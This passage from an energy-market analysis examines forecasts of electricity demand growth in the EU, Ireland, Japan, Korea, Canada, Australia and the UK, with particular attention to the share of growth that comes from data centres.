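The industrial recovery that the IEA's forecast assumes has shown little sign of starting so far. A score above 50 on the purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey, means that manufacturing is expanding. According to the IEA, the index exceeded 50 only once in more than 40 months, in August 2025. Chemical output fell in 2025, and the industry was operating 9.5% below its pre-crisis capacity. Motor vehicle production was about 10% lower than in 2019. Steel and aluminum production held steady. Pharmaceutical production grew strongly, but it uses far less electricity than metal smelting.

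S&P Global reports that analysts now regard much of the loss in energy-intensive industries as permanent, and LSEG reaches a similar conclusion. The IEA's figure of a 50 TWh increase is compatible with that view, since industry used about 90 TWh less in 2025 than in 2021 and the increase would restore only a little over half of that.

Some of the 50 TWh could also come from new projects rather than reopened factories. Energy Aspects expects hydrogen projects, electric steel furnaces and new battery and semiconductor plants in its six markets to add 16.8 TWh by 2030, and is highly confident that companies will complete them. The 16.8 TWh would be a third of the IEA's figure for industry, leaving about 33 TWh to come from an industrial recovery or from projects in other countries.

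High electricity prices could prevent that recovery. The Commission wants industrial electricity to cost no more than twice as much as gas by 2030, but in Germany it costs 2.93 times as much. EU rules allow governments to subsidize industrial electricity for up to three years, and Germany and Italy are doing so.

Most of the forecast growth in EU demand comes from outside industry, however. If industrial demand did not grow and the rest of the forecast held, total demand would rise by 245 TWh, or 1.9% a year instead of 2.3%. If industry added only the 17 TWh from new projects and transport added 70 TWh instead of just over 100 TWh, total demand would grow by about 1.8% a year. That is still twice the 2025 rate, and demand would regain its 2021 level in 2028. A larger risk than weak industrial growth is that electricity demand from buildings and vehicles speeds up less than the IEA expects.

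### 2026 and the gas price shock

Early evidence from 2026 gives the forecast some support. In July 2025 the IEA expected EU demand to grow by 1.5% in 2026. A year later, after the loss of gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, it raised that figure to 2%, or about 50 TWh. A market review published the same month by a Spanish consultancy, AleaSoft Energy Forecasting (2026), also reported that higher demand had helped raise prices in most major European markets in the first half of the year.

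The IEA attributes that growth to electrification but also to a colder first quarter and heat waves, so some of it will not last. Fraunhofer ISE (2026), a German solar research institute, likewise reported that a June heat wave increased electricity demand for cooling. The IEA has published no weather-adjusted figure for 2026, so it isn't clear how much of the acceleration from 0.9% to 2% is underlying growth. If the 2% forecast is right, demand will need to grow by only about 1.9% in 2027 to reach its 2021 level that year. The recovery date could then move back to 2027, though a mild winter could easily prevent that.

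The 2026 gas shock has hurt electricity demand less than the 2022 shock did. Gas plants often set the price of electricity, so expensive gas can make factories cut production. Gas prices rose by 60% between February and March 2026, yet the average EU wholesale electricity price fell by 9%, according to a Eurelectric analysis in Review Energy's *Renewable generation limits the impact of higher gas prices in Europe* (2026). Demand is lower in spring, and renewable generation was strong. But in the second quarter, wholesale prices were more than 30% higher than a year earlier, according to the IEA.

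Businesses' electricity bills have not yet risen with wholesale prices. Eurostat's *Non-household electricity prices fall further in 2026* (2026), published in November by the EU's statistics office, reports that the prices they pay fell again. Many companies buy electricity on contracts that fix the price in advance, so some of the increase may reach them only when they renew. That would weigh on industrial demand in 2027, when the IEA's forecast relies on a recovery.

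In the longer term, however, expensive gas could raise electricity demand by making heat pumps and electric furnaces more attractive. S&P Global's analysts warned in March that the crisis might push short-term and long-term demand in different directions.

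## Ireland: a country where data centers led the growth

Ireland is the clearest case of data centers driving a country's electricity demand, because its Central Statistics Office (CSO) has meter readings for them. The CSO reports that data centers used 7.66 TWh in 2025, or 23% of all metered electricity. That share was up from 5% in 2015 and exceeded the 18% used by urban households.

### How the statistics office finds data centers

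Irish meter records don't show which customers are data centers, so CSO staff have to find them among about 2.6 million meters. According to the background notes to the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*, staff check what business the largest electricity users are in and examine every meter that records more than one gigawatt-hour (a thousandth of a terawatt-hour) a year. They also search for the names of known operators and go through certain business parks, with a lower threshold of half a gigawatt-hour. A site counts as a data center if it uses a lot of electricity, employs few people and has no other obvious purpose, such as making cement.

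Unlike the US estimates, the Irish figures need no assumptions about servers, but they depend on the office's judgment about which meters to include.

The method misses very small data centers and server rooms inside offices. This matters little, since a hundred sites just below the half-gigawatt-hour threshold would add less than 1% to the total. The method can also miss a new data center in its first months, before its electricity use has grown enough to stand out. When the statistics office finds one, it revises the figures for earlier years. A potentially larger gap is the electricity that data centers generate themselves, which doesn't pass through a mains meter.

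### How much of the growth came from data centers

| Metered electricity, TWh | Data centers | All other customers | Total | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.24 | 23.36 | 24.60 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1.48 | 23.87 | 25.36 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1.76 | 23.96 | 25.73 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2.18 | 24.55 | 26.73 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2.49 | 24.02 | 26.51 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3.03 | 24.03 | 27.06 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4.01 | 24.49 | 28.51 | 14% |
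| 2022 | 5.27 | 24.55 | 29.82 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6.34 | 24.24 | 30.58 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6.97 | 24.93 | 31.90 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.66 | 25.32 | 32.99 | 23% |

Ireland's total electricity use rose by 8.39 TWh, or 34%, over the ten years. Data centers accounted for 6.42 TWh, or 77%, of the increase. Without them, demand would have grown by 8.4%, or 0.8% a year instead of 3%.

That calculation assumes that other customers would have used the same amount of electricity without the data centers. But some of the companies that own them also employ many people in Ireland, and the office tries to count their other premises separately. If some of those jobs came with the data centers, other demand would have grown even less without them.

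The data centers' share of growth also changed a great deal over the decade.

| Period | Total growth, TWh | Data centers, TWh | All other customers, TWh | Data centers' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015-2019 | 1.91 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 2019-2023 | 4.08 | 3.85 | 0.23 | 94% |
| 2023-2025 | 2.40 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 55% |

From 2018 to 2023, electricity demand from Irish customers other than data centers fell by about 1%, similar to the flat demand in other advanced economies, while data center demand grew rapidly. Over the next two years, demand from those other customers rose by more than 1 TWh.

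In 2025, metered electricity use rose by 3.4%, in line with the IEA's figure of more than 3%. The IEA attributes the growth to both electrification and data centers, and data centers accounted for 64% of the metered increase. Weather probably explains only a little of the rest. According to EirGrid and SONI's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035*, a yearly forecast from the grid operators of Ireland and Northern Ireland, each one-degree drop in temperature raises Irish demand by about 40 megawatts. A winter quarter one degree colder would add less than 0.1 TWh, compared with the 0.39 TWh that customers other than data centers added in 2025.

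### Limits on new connections

By 2021, data centers were using 14% of Ireland's electricity, and EirGrid had warned that it might struggle to keep the system secure. The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), considered a formal moratorium on new connections but rejected it as contrary to government policy, according to the Irish law firm Philip Lee. Instead, in November 2021, it told the grid companies to assess each application on criteria that included whether the local grid had room and whether the data center could bring its own generation or storage to match its demand.

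*CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by another law firm, William Fry, describes this as a moratorium in all but name. EirGrid and SONI report that only one new data center had met the criteria and signed a contract by June 2025, which supports that view.

Growth slowed, but not right away. Data centers' electricity use grew by a record 1.26 TWh in 2022, the first full year of the new rules. It grew by 1.07 TWh in 2023, 0.63 TWh in 2024 and 0.69 TWh in 2025, and its growth rate fell from over 30% to about 10%.

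The rules probably explain only part of the slowdown, because they didn't affect companies that already had contracts. Data centers and other large technology sites hold contracts for about 2,400 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to a megawatt for these customers, but used only 959 MVA, or 40%, in 2024. Almost all of the unused capacity is around Dublin and was contracted before the 2021 rules, so many operators could have expanded faster. However, a company with a full building can't use another company's contract, and projects that the rules stopped in 2022 would not have used electricity until a few years later. Metering data alone isn't enough to determine how much each of these factors contributed to the slowdown.

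Some of the demand may have gone abroad. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) reported in July that access to power was reshaping the Irish market. Dublin still had 15% of the data center capacity in five major western European cities, compared with 18% each for Frankfurt and Paris.

### The new connection policy

In December 2025 the regulator replaced the 2021 rules with a policy that gives new data centers a way to connect, on conditions. The CRU sets out three main ones:

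- The developer must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the size of the connection, and must offer it in the wholesale electricity market.
- New renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland must supply at least 80% of the data center's yearly demand. Projects with existing state support contracts don't count, and developers have six years to get the new ones running.
- The grid companies must consider whether the specific location has room, instead of judging by region.

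The generation and renewable conditions apply to data centers with connections above 10 MVA, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). A data center that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 GWh a year, so its owner would have to secure about 700 GWh a year from new renewable projects. That would take about 270 megawatts of wind turbines if they produce 30% of their maximum output on average. The owner would also need around 100 megawatts of gas plants or batteries.

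In Dublin, the first condition currently rules out new projects. When a fault occurs on a power line, every generator nearby feeds current into it, and circuit breakers can interrupt only a limited amount. Dublin's grid is already near that limit. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), published in May, treats the greater Dublin area as fully constrained because the power plants that new data centers must bring would add to this current. EirGrid plans to relieve the constraint with more high-voltage lines, which will take years.

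Outside Dublin, EirGrid sees room for 50 to 100 MW around each of Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150 to 300 MW in total. Data centers running constantly at that capacity would use 1.3 to 2.6 TWh a year. But the substations there already have so much work scheduled that new connections may have to wait until the mid-2030s. Companies have expressed interest in building another 6 GW of data centers, which would double Ireland's peak demand, but the new policy is unlikely to add much to consumption before 2030.

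### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

The IEA expects Irish demand to grow by 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. EirGrid's median forecast, issued in early 2026, is almost the same.

| EirGrid forecast, TWh | 2024 (actual) | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Growth per year, 2025-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35.2 | 36.5 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 1.8% |
| Median | 35.2 | 37.2 | 44.6 | 49.2 | 3.7% |
| High | 35.2 | 37.7 | 48.6 | 53.9 | 5.2% |

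These totals are higher than the metered ones because they include power that customers generate for themselves and losses in the wires, which take 7% to 8% of the electricity produced.

The median forecast already looks too high for 2025. Using data up to June 2025, EirGrid expected demand to grow by 5.7% that year, but metered use grew by 3.4%, less than even the low scenario's 3.8%. The comparison isn't exact because EirGrid adjusts its 2024 figure for temperature. If demand in 2025 was about 36.4 TWh, it would have to grow by more than 4% a year to reach the median figure for 2030.

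EirGrid expects data centers and other large technology sites to use 32% of all electricity in 2030, or about 14.3 TWh in the median scenario. Their 959 MVA in 2024 corresponds to at most 8.4 TWh, so they would add about 6 TWh in six years, a little over 60% of all growth in electricity use. The 8.4 TWh figure exceeds the 6.97 TWh metered at data centers, mainly because EirGrid's category includes other technology sites. EirGrid's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026-2035 Inputs & Assumptions for Ireland* limits the category to sites with dedicated high-voltage connections, which excludes smaller data centers.

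EirGrid's published figures allow a rough split of the growth through 2035 in the median scenario.

| Source of growth, 2024-2035 | TWh | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers and other large technology sites | 8.0 | 57% | 911 MVA more, running constantly |
| Heat pumps | 2.7 | 19% | From 2% to 7% of demand |
| Electric vehicles and everything else | 3.3 | 24% | Remainder |
| Total | 14.0 | 100% | EirGrid |

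Electric vehicles probably account for most of the last row. EirGrid assumes 768,000 electric vehicles in 2030 and about 150,000 more cars a year after that, or roughly 1.5 million by 2035. At 2,000 kWh each, they would use 3 TWh. Demand from the rest of the economy would barely grow, because EirGrid expects efficiency gains to offset much of the extra demand from new homes.

Data centers would have to grow faster than they do now to meet EirGrid's forecast for 2030. The forecast assumes that they and other technology sites will add about 1 TWh a year, while data centers added 0.69 TWh in 2025. The forecast for 2035 is easier to reach because it requires an average of only about 0.7 TWh a year. EirGrid includes only sites that already have contracts, so this growth doesn't depend on the new connection policy. According to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026), a parliamentary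 committee heard in September that data centers could account for about 35% of demand by 2035. EirGrid's median figures imply a slightly lower share of 33%.

The heat pump forecast depends heavily on housebuilding. EirGrid expects 675,000 heat pumps in 2030, 426,000 of them in recently built homes. It assumes that Ireland builds about 50,000 homes a year, the government's target, and that every one has a heat pump. At the current pace of about 35,000 homes a year, there would be around 90,000 fewer heat pumps by 2030. EirGrid has already lowered its assumptions for electric vehicles and for heat pumps in older homes. It used to assume that Ireland would meet its climate targets, which include 927,000 electric vehicles by 2030, but now uses projections of what existing policies will achieve.

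### What Ireland can and can't show about Europe

Ireland uses just over 1% of the EU's electricity, but it may have accounted for about a seventh of the growth in electricity use by EU data centers in 2025. If data centers across the EU had added as much demand relative to total electricity use as Ireland's did, they would have added about 53 TWh that year. That is more than twice the growth in the EU's total demand and about ten times what EU data centers probably added.

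Dublin could take in so many data centers partly because of power lines built in the 1980s. Ireland built two large lines from the Moneypoint power station in the west to Dublin, and EirGrid says these and other lines from that period left enough spare capacity for the boom. Few other places had both that capacity and the same appeal to technology companies. Ireland also has little heavy industry, so it had no large industrial decline like Germany's to offset the growth in electricity demand.

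The limits Ireland ran into are also partly specific to its grid. Peak demand on the whole island is about 7.5 GW, and only direct-current cables link its grid to other countries. These cables don't steady the grid the way ordinary alternating-current connections do. When the voltage dips, some data centers abruptly cut their demand, which disturbs the whole system. The much larger continental grid can absorb such a drop in demand more easily.

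In Ireland, contracted capacity can take many years to become demand. Data centers and other large technology sites there used only 40% of their contracted capacity in 2024. EirGrid and SONI expect that figure to reach about 78% in the median scenario and 91% in the high one by 2035, nearly 14 years after the regulator restricted new connections. Signed contracts are much firmer than the connection requests that Texas counts, but a forecast that assumed these sites would use their full contracted capacity would have overstated their 2024 demand by a factor of 2.5.

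## Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

These five countries account for most of the advanced economies' electricity use outside the United States and the EU. The IEA expects demand in Australia, Canada, Japan and Korea to grow faster through 2030 than it did in the past decade. For Canada and Japan, however, it expects slower growth than in 2025, when unusual weather raised demand.

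The IEA's July 2026 update covers demand in the largest economies but not in these five countries, so national bodies are better sources for 2026.

### Japan

Japanese customers' electricity use fell from 851 TWh in fiscal 2014 to about 803 TWh in fiscal 2025, according to OCCTO's *全国及び供給区域ごとの需要想定（2026年度）* (2026), a yearly forecast from the body that coordinates Japan's regional grids. (Japanese fiscal years start in April.) Households, commercial customers and industry each reduced their use by 5.6%.

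The IEA reports a sharp reversal in Japan in 2025, with electricity use growing by about 1.6% based on the first 11 months. It attributes the growth to the weather, data centers and electrification. Yet OCCTO, the Japanese grid coordinator that supplied the agency's data, estimates that use fell by 0.2% in fiscal 2025.

Weather is probably the main reason for the discrepancy, although the two periods also differ by three months. OCCTO's worksheet for the northern island of Hokkaido, *供給区域需要想定（年度）* (2026), puts demand there in fiscal 2025 at 30.2 TWh before correcting for weather and 29.6 TWh afterward. The national forecast uses Hokkaido's corrected peak, so the forecast's other figures for 2025 are probably corrected too. A nationwide correction as large as Hokkaido's, 1.9%, would cancel all the growth the IEA reports. Other regions may have needed smaller corrections, but Japan's underlying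 demand may well have been flat in 2025.

For 2026-2030, the IEA expects growth of about 1.2% a year, rising from around 1% in 2026 to 1.5% in 2030. Household use would fall by 0.6% a year while commercial and industrial use rose by 1.8%. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of demand:

(25% × −0.6%) + (75% × 1.8%) = 1.2%

The forecast therefore implies that households use about a quarter of Japan's electricity. OCCTO's household category accounts for 37%, but it also includes street lights and small shops and workshops. A household share of 37% would lower total growth to 0.9%.

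OCCTO's own forecast is much lower.

| Japan, TWh by fiscal year | 2014 | 2025 (estimate) | 2030 | 2035 | Change, 2025-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households and small businesses | 310.7 | 293.4 | 284.7 | 276.6 | -8.6 |
| Commercial | 204.9 | 193.5 | 194.3 | 195.2 | +0.9 |
| Industrial | 335.1 | 316.5 | 345.2 | 374.3 | +28.7 |
| Total | 850.8 | 803.4 | 824.3 | 846.1 | +20.9 |

Demand would grow by 0.5% a year and still be below its 2014 level in 2035. The industrial row is misleading because it includes most new data centers. OCCTO forecasts large new data centers and chip factories separately from other demand, since past trends can't predict them. It expects the data centers to use 24.3 TWh in fiscal 2030, up from 4.8 TWh in fiscal 2026, and the chip factories to use 6.5 TWh, up from 1.8 TWh. Together they would add about 24 TWh in four years, but total demand would rise by only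 21 TWh because all other use would shrink by about 3 TWh.

Electrification may explain part of the gap between the two forecasts. The IEA counts it as a cause of growth, while OCCTO mostly extrapolates from past trends and warns that a policy-driven switch to electricity could make its forecast wrong.

OCCTO always includes a project in its demand forecast once the developer has agreed to pay a share of the grid construction costs. It includes earlier-stage projects only if the regional grid company considers them likely. Even so, delays and design changes, mainly at data centers, led OCCTO to cut its forecast for fiscal 2034 by 10 TWh from the previous year's forecast. That earlier forecast had demand growing by 0.6% a year, with the fastest growth in Hokkaido (The Japan Times, 2025). In the new forecast, the Tokyo area accounts for almost 70% of national growth between fiscal 2026 and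 2035.

OCCTO's forecast may be too low for Kyushu, the southern island where many chip makers are building factories. Kyushu Electric Power (2025) expects demand there to be 20% to 30% higher in fiscal 2034 than in 2025, compared with about 3% in OCCTO's forecast at the time. The company's estimate would mean an extra 17 to 26 TWh, about as much as OCCTO expects the whole country to add by 2030. But a power company has an interest in telling investors that demand will grow, and its estimate includes factories that companies have not yet committed to build.

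In January, before the gas shock, OCCTO forecast no growth in electricity demand for fiscal 2026. According to the IEA, Japan's wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter were more than 30% higher than a year earlier, which gives customers another reason to use less.

### Korea

Korea's electricity demand kept growing through much of the period when demand in other advanced economies stagnated. In 2025 it was roughly flat, according to the IEA, despite the hottest July on record and a record load of 104 GW in August. A heat wave can raise peak load without adding much to annual demand. An extra 5 GW for 100 hours is 0.5 TWh, or about 0.1% of Korea's annual use.

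The IEA expects growth of 1.3% a year through 2030 and names three main causes: new semiconductor manufacturing clusters, AI data centers and electrification.

South Korea's government publishes its own demand forecast in a 15-year basic plan. It was due to finalize the latest plan, for 2026-2040, by the end of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First General Committee Meeting for 12th Basic Electricity Plan Held*. In an April draft, demand reaches 657.6 to 694.1 TWh in 2040, according to The Korea Times' *Power demand forecast to increase nearly 30% by 2040* (2026). If "nearly 30%" refers to the upper figure, current demand is about 540 TWh and growth would average 1.3% to 1.7% a year. The low end matches the IEA's rate.

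The Asia Business Daily's *Peak Power Demand Projected to Reach 131.8 GW by 2040* gives a breakdown of the lower figure.

| Korea's April 2026 draft for 2040 | TWh |
|---|---|
| Demand before the additions below | 612.4 |
| Electrification | +112.6 |
| Advanced industries, such as chips | +29.3 |
| Data centers | +26.5 |
| Savings from demand management | -123.2 |
| Total | 657.6 |

(The newspaper prints the savings as 132.2 TWh, but only 123.2 fits the other figures.)

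In this draft, electrification accounts for two-thirds of the three additions, and data centers for less than a sixth. On June 29, the government then announced three industrial "mega-projects", including chip factories in the southwestern Honam region and gigawatt-scale AI data centers, according to BizHankook. In August, planners raised their forecast of peak demand in 2040 by almost 27 GW to account for them (The Asia Business Daily, *Impact of Mega Projects" Maximum Power Demand Up 19.4%*, 2026). The new forecast is 158.4 to 165 GW.

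If the additional load averaged 85% of its peak, as OCCTO's figures imply for Japan's new data centers, it would use about 200 TWh a year. That is more than a third of Korea's current demand and far more than the draft's figure for electrification. The main expected cause of growth thus changed from electrification to chips and computing in four months.

This is better evidence of government ambitions than of demand in 2030, because the projects will take years to build and the revised figures are for 2040. The Korea Times editorial *Korea's AI ambition faces power crunch* (2026) cited the size of the revision as a reason for a more dynamic forecasting system.

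### Why chip factories are a separate category

A chip factory runs day and night, using electricity for production machinery, vacuum pumps and cooling, and to keep the air in its clean rooms free of dust and at a constant temperature. The IEA counts this electricity use under industry, not buildings. A new factory is not electrification, because the work never ran on another fuel, and it is not a data center, because it makes chips and doesn't run computing services on them.

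AI nonetheless drives part of this demand. Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the current shortage gives them a strong reason to expand. Some of the electricity used to make AI servers for a US data center is counted in Korea's industrial demand, often months before the data center uses any. The same factories supply phones, cars and ordinary computers, and national statistics don't divide their electricity use by customer.

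The share of growth due to AI differs from the share due to data centers because the AI share includes part of the chip industry and excludes the many data centers that do other work.

The distinction matters more in Korea than in Japan. In OCCTO's forecast for Japan, new chip factories use about a quarter as much electricity as new data centers in 2030. In Korea's April draft, advanced industries add slightly more demand than data centers.

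Forecasts for chip factories and data centers share a problem, since both rely on companies' own plans. For the previous basic plan, Korean chip makers told planners that they would need 15.4 GW by 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Carbon-Free Bidding, SMR, LNG Cogeneration*. Drawing that much power constantly would use 135 TWh a year, a quarter of the country's current demand. The April draft adds only 29.3 TWh for advanced industries by 2040. Planners must have discounted the companies' plans heavily or counted some of the demand elsewhere.

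### Canada

Canada had the fastest demand growth of the five in 2025, at just over 3%, after only 0.4% in 2024 and a decade of effectively flat demand. The IEA bases the 2025 estimate on data through October. It says an increase of almost 10% in heating degree days contributed to the growth, but doesn't estimate how much.

A rough calculation is possible because electricity used for heating rises about in line with heating degree days:

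share of electricity used for heating × rise in heating degree days = growth due to cold

Many Canadians heat with electricity, especially in Quebec. If heating uses 15% to 20% of the country's electricity, a 10% rise in heating degree days adds 1.5% to 2% to total demand, or half to two-thirds of the growth in 2025. The remaining growth of 1% to 1.5% is close to the IEA's forecast of 1.3% a year through 2030.

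The heating share is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out air conditioning. The year 2025 also had one day fewer than 2024, which reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Still, Canada's 3% growth is a poor guide to the rest of the decade. If coming winters are as mild as the one in early 2024, demand could fall even while data centers and electric cars add to it.

The IEA expects data centers and the electrification of heating and transport to support growth through 2030, but doesn't say how much each will add. In Ontario, Canada's most populous province, the grid operator IESO expects demand to grow by 65% by 2050, or a little over 2% a year (*2026 Annual Planning Outlook in 5 Graphs and a Map*, 2026). The causes include economic development and population growth, which would have raised demand in earlier decades too.

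The near term is less certain. In a summary of the same outlook, IESO (2026) reports some short-term effects on demand and assumes larger efficiency savings than before, because the province has expanded its programs. Data centers add to the uncertainty. IESO's *2026 APO Demand Forecast Module* (2026) classes them as "large step loads", meaning that a single customer can add a lot of demand at once. A forecast based on population or GDP would miss such an increase.

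### Australia

Australia's electricity demand rose by just over 1% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow by 1.2% a year from 2026 to 2030. Demand is unusually hard to measure in Australia because more than a third of households have rooftop solar panels.

A house that uses 20 kWh a day and has solar panels producing 15 kWh draws a net 5 kWh from the grid. If the family then buys an electric car that needs 6 kWh a day and adds panels that produce another 8 kWh, its electricity use rises to 26 kWh but its net draw falls to 3 kWh, which grid statistics would show as a decline in demand.

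The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) publishes both measures for its main grid, which serves the eastern and southeastern states. "Underlying" consumption is all the electricity customers use, and "delivered" consumption is what the grid supplies minus the power they send back. The figures below come from the central scenario in AEMO's *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026). The household rows are partly calculated from other totals in that report.

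| Australia's main grid, TWh | 2025-26 | 2035-36 (forecast) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying consumption, all customers | 204.2 | 308.4 | +104.2 |
| Delivered consumption, all customers | 175.7 | 249.4 | +73.7 |
| Underlying consumption, households | 60.9 | 78.4 | +17.5 |
| Delivered consumption, households | 37.6 | 27.9 | -9.7 |

In the year to June 2026, customers' own generation supplied 28.5 TWh, or 14% of all electricity use, which was therefore not counted in grid demand. By 2035-36 it would supply 59 TWh. Households would use 29% more electricity than now but take about 25% less from the grid.

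Data centers' share of demand growth also depends on the measure. AEMO expects their use to rise from about 5 TWh to 34 TWh over the decade, an increase equal to 39% of the growth in delivered consumption but only 28% of the growth in underlying consumption. Data centers need far more electricity than panels on their own roofs could produce, so nearly all of their use appears in grid statistics, while rooftop solar keeps much of the growth in household use out of them. Grid figures therefore overstate data centers' share of growth wherever rooftop solar is spreading quickly.

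The measured average load of data centers on Australia's main grid rose from nearly 200 MW in January 2018 to more than 700 MW in June 2026, according to AEMO's *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026). An extra 500 MW uses about 4.4 TWh a year, so data centers added roughly 0.5 TWh to annual demand each year, or about a quarter of a percentage point of growth. AEMO forecasts that they will add about 2.5 TWh a year until 2029-30, five times as much.

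Much of that increase could come from data centers that are already open. Their grid connections total 2.2 GW, but they used only 27% of that capacity on average in early 2026. AEMO expects mature sites to use 45% to 51%, and operators often say they need five to ten years to reach full load. At 50%, these sites would use about 9.6 TWh a year, nearly halfway from today's 5 TWh to the 15 TWh forecast for 2029-30.

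The rest depends on new projects, many of which fail. Grid companies told AEMO of 225 projects with a combined capacity of 67 GW, up from 38 GW a year earlier. Developers had canceled about 36% of the projects on the previous year's list, including more than 30% of those that grid companies had classed as "committed". Running at 50% of capacity, 67 GW would use about 290 TWh a year, well above the main grid's entire consumption today. AEMO gives each project a probability based on how similar ones progressed over the past year, then averages the result with a forecast based on economic demand for computing. AEMO's forecast of 34 TWh for 2035-36 would need only about 6 GW of new capacity, also running at 50%.

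Data centers would be the largest source of growth through 2030 but not over the whole decade. AEMO's figures for their share of grid consumption imply that total consumption will grow by about 2% a year until 2029-30, with data centers accounting for roughly two-thirds of the increase. By 2035-36, electric vehicles would account for 7% of grid consumption and newly electrified business equipment for 9%. Together they would use about 40 TWh, more than data centers.

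These later increases are less certain. Australians have recently bought fewer battery-electric cars and more hybrids than AEMO expected, so it lowered its forecast for vehicles in the next few years. It has also pushed back its forecast for hydrogen production after companies delayed or canceled many projects.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's electricity use mostly declined from the mid-2000s and rose by only about 0.5% in 2025. The IEA expects annual growth to average 1.8% through 2030, reaching 3.6% by the end of the decade.

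Those two figures imply very little growth at first. If the rate rose in equal steps to 3.6% in 2030, it would have to start at zero in 2026 for the average to be 1.8%:

(0% + 0.9% + 1.8% + 2.7% + 3.6%) ÷ 5 = 1.8%

Starting from demand of roughly 300 TWh, this path adds about 28 TWh in five years, including 20 TWh in 2029 and 2030. Growth may not rise in equal steps, but any path that averages 1.8% and ends at 3.6% puts a large part of the increase late in the decade. The forecast is therefore hard to test early, because weak growth in 2026 or 2027 would not be evidence against it.

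Growth of 3.6% in UK electricity demand in 2030 would be about 11 TWh. UK rules set a target of zero emissions for 80% of new cars sold that year. In a market of two million cars, that would be 1.6 million, which would eventually add 3.8 TWh to annual demand at 2,400 kWh each. Heat pump sales of 400,000, about four times the recent level, would add 1.6 TWh at 4,000 kWh each. The remaining 6 TWh or so would have to come from data centers, industry and other uses.

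If data centers accounted for all of that, companies would have to open about 1.4 GW of capacity in one year, running at an average load of 50%. This would add almost as much consumption as all of Ireland's data centers used in 2025. More likely, the acceleration depends on electric cars, heat pumps, data centers and some industrial recovery together. If car makers missed the 2030 target or data centers were connected to the grid late, growth would fall short of 3.6%.

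Local grid planners give more weight to households. UK Power Networks runs the local grids in London and the surrounding regions, and its *2026 DFES Report* (2026) bases its demand scenarios mainly on technologies that consumers choose. In those areas, household decisions about cars and heating could affect demand as much as data center construction.

### Recorded and forecast growth

The forecasts below are the IEA's. The third column gives the evidence on how much of the recorded growth is likely to last.

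| Country | Recorded growth in 2025 | Evidence on lasting growth | Forecast per year, 2026-2030 | Total by 2030 | What the forecast still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 1.6% | Probably close to none after correcting for weather | 1.2% | 6% | Data centers and chip factories that open on time |
| Korea | About 0% | None in 2025, despite a record peak | 1.3% | 7% | New chip clusters, data centers and electrification |
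| Canada | Just over 3% | Perhaps 1-1.5%, with the rest due to cold | 1.3% | 7% | Data centers, electric heating and electric vehicles |
| Australia | Just over 1% | Metered data center growth, averaging about 0.25 points a year since 2018 | 1.2% | 6% | Fuller use of existing data centers, plus new ones |
| United Kingdom | About 0.5% | Too small to separate from weather | 1.8% | 9% | A rise in yearly growth to 3.6% by 2030 |

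## All advanced economies together: how large the data center share is

Data centers accounted for about a third of the growth in advanced economies' electricity demand in 2025, although they use only about 3% of the group's electricity. If the IEA's forecasts hold, they will account for about a quarter of the growth from 2025 to 2030.

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) projected that data centers would account for more than 20% of electricity demand growth in advanced economies to 2030, compared with about 5% in emerging economies and about 10% worldwide.

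The "more than 20%" figure is best read as a minimum. The IEA's latest forecast implies that demand in advanced economies will grow by about 1,240 TWh between 2024 and 2030. US data centers would add 243 TWh, or 20% of that growth. European data centers would add 45 TWh, bringing the share to 23% before counting any in Japan, Korea, Canada or Australia.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised its projection of worldwide data center electricity use in 2030 from about 950 TWh to about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). This is consistent with the possible doubling by 2030 described in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). If advanced economies accounted for 60% of the extra 50 TWh, data centers' share of electricity demand growth in those economies would rise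 by about two percentage points.

### The estimate for 2025

Electricity demand in advanced economies grew by about 160 TWh in 2025. The IEA puts the growth rate at 1.6%, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. Together, these figures imply that the group used about 10,000 TWh in 2024. The United States and the EU used 6,611 TWh of that. The remaining total of roughly 3,400 TWh is plausible for Japan, Korea, Canada, Mexico, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the smaller members.

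Adding up the countries gives 53 to 55 TWh of growth from data centers.

| Growth in data center use, 2025 | TWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45 | IEA, half of US growth |
| European Union | about 5 | IEA projection for Europe, scaled down |
| All other advanced economies | 3 to 5 | Rough guess |
| Total | 53 to 55 | |

An estimate that starts from the world total is slightly lower. Data centers worldwide used 70 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. China accounted for 25% of data center electricity use in 2024, or about 104 TWh. The IEA reports that electricity use by China's information technology and digital services, which include data centers and 5G networks, grew by 17% in 2025. If electricity use by Chinese data centers grew at the same rate, it rose by about 18 TWh. India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East probably added a few TWh more, which leaves 48 to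 50 TWh for the advanced economies.

A middle estimate is that data centers account for 52 TWh, or 32%, of the growth in advanced economies' electricity demand. The two methods agree closely, but both depend on the IEA's model of server shipments, so their agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it would be if they were independent. Meter readings from Ireland and Australia support only about 1.2 TWh of the 52 TWh.

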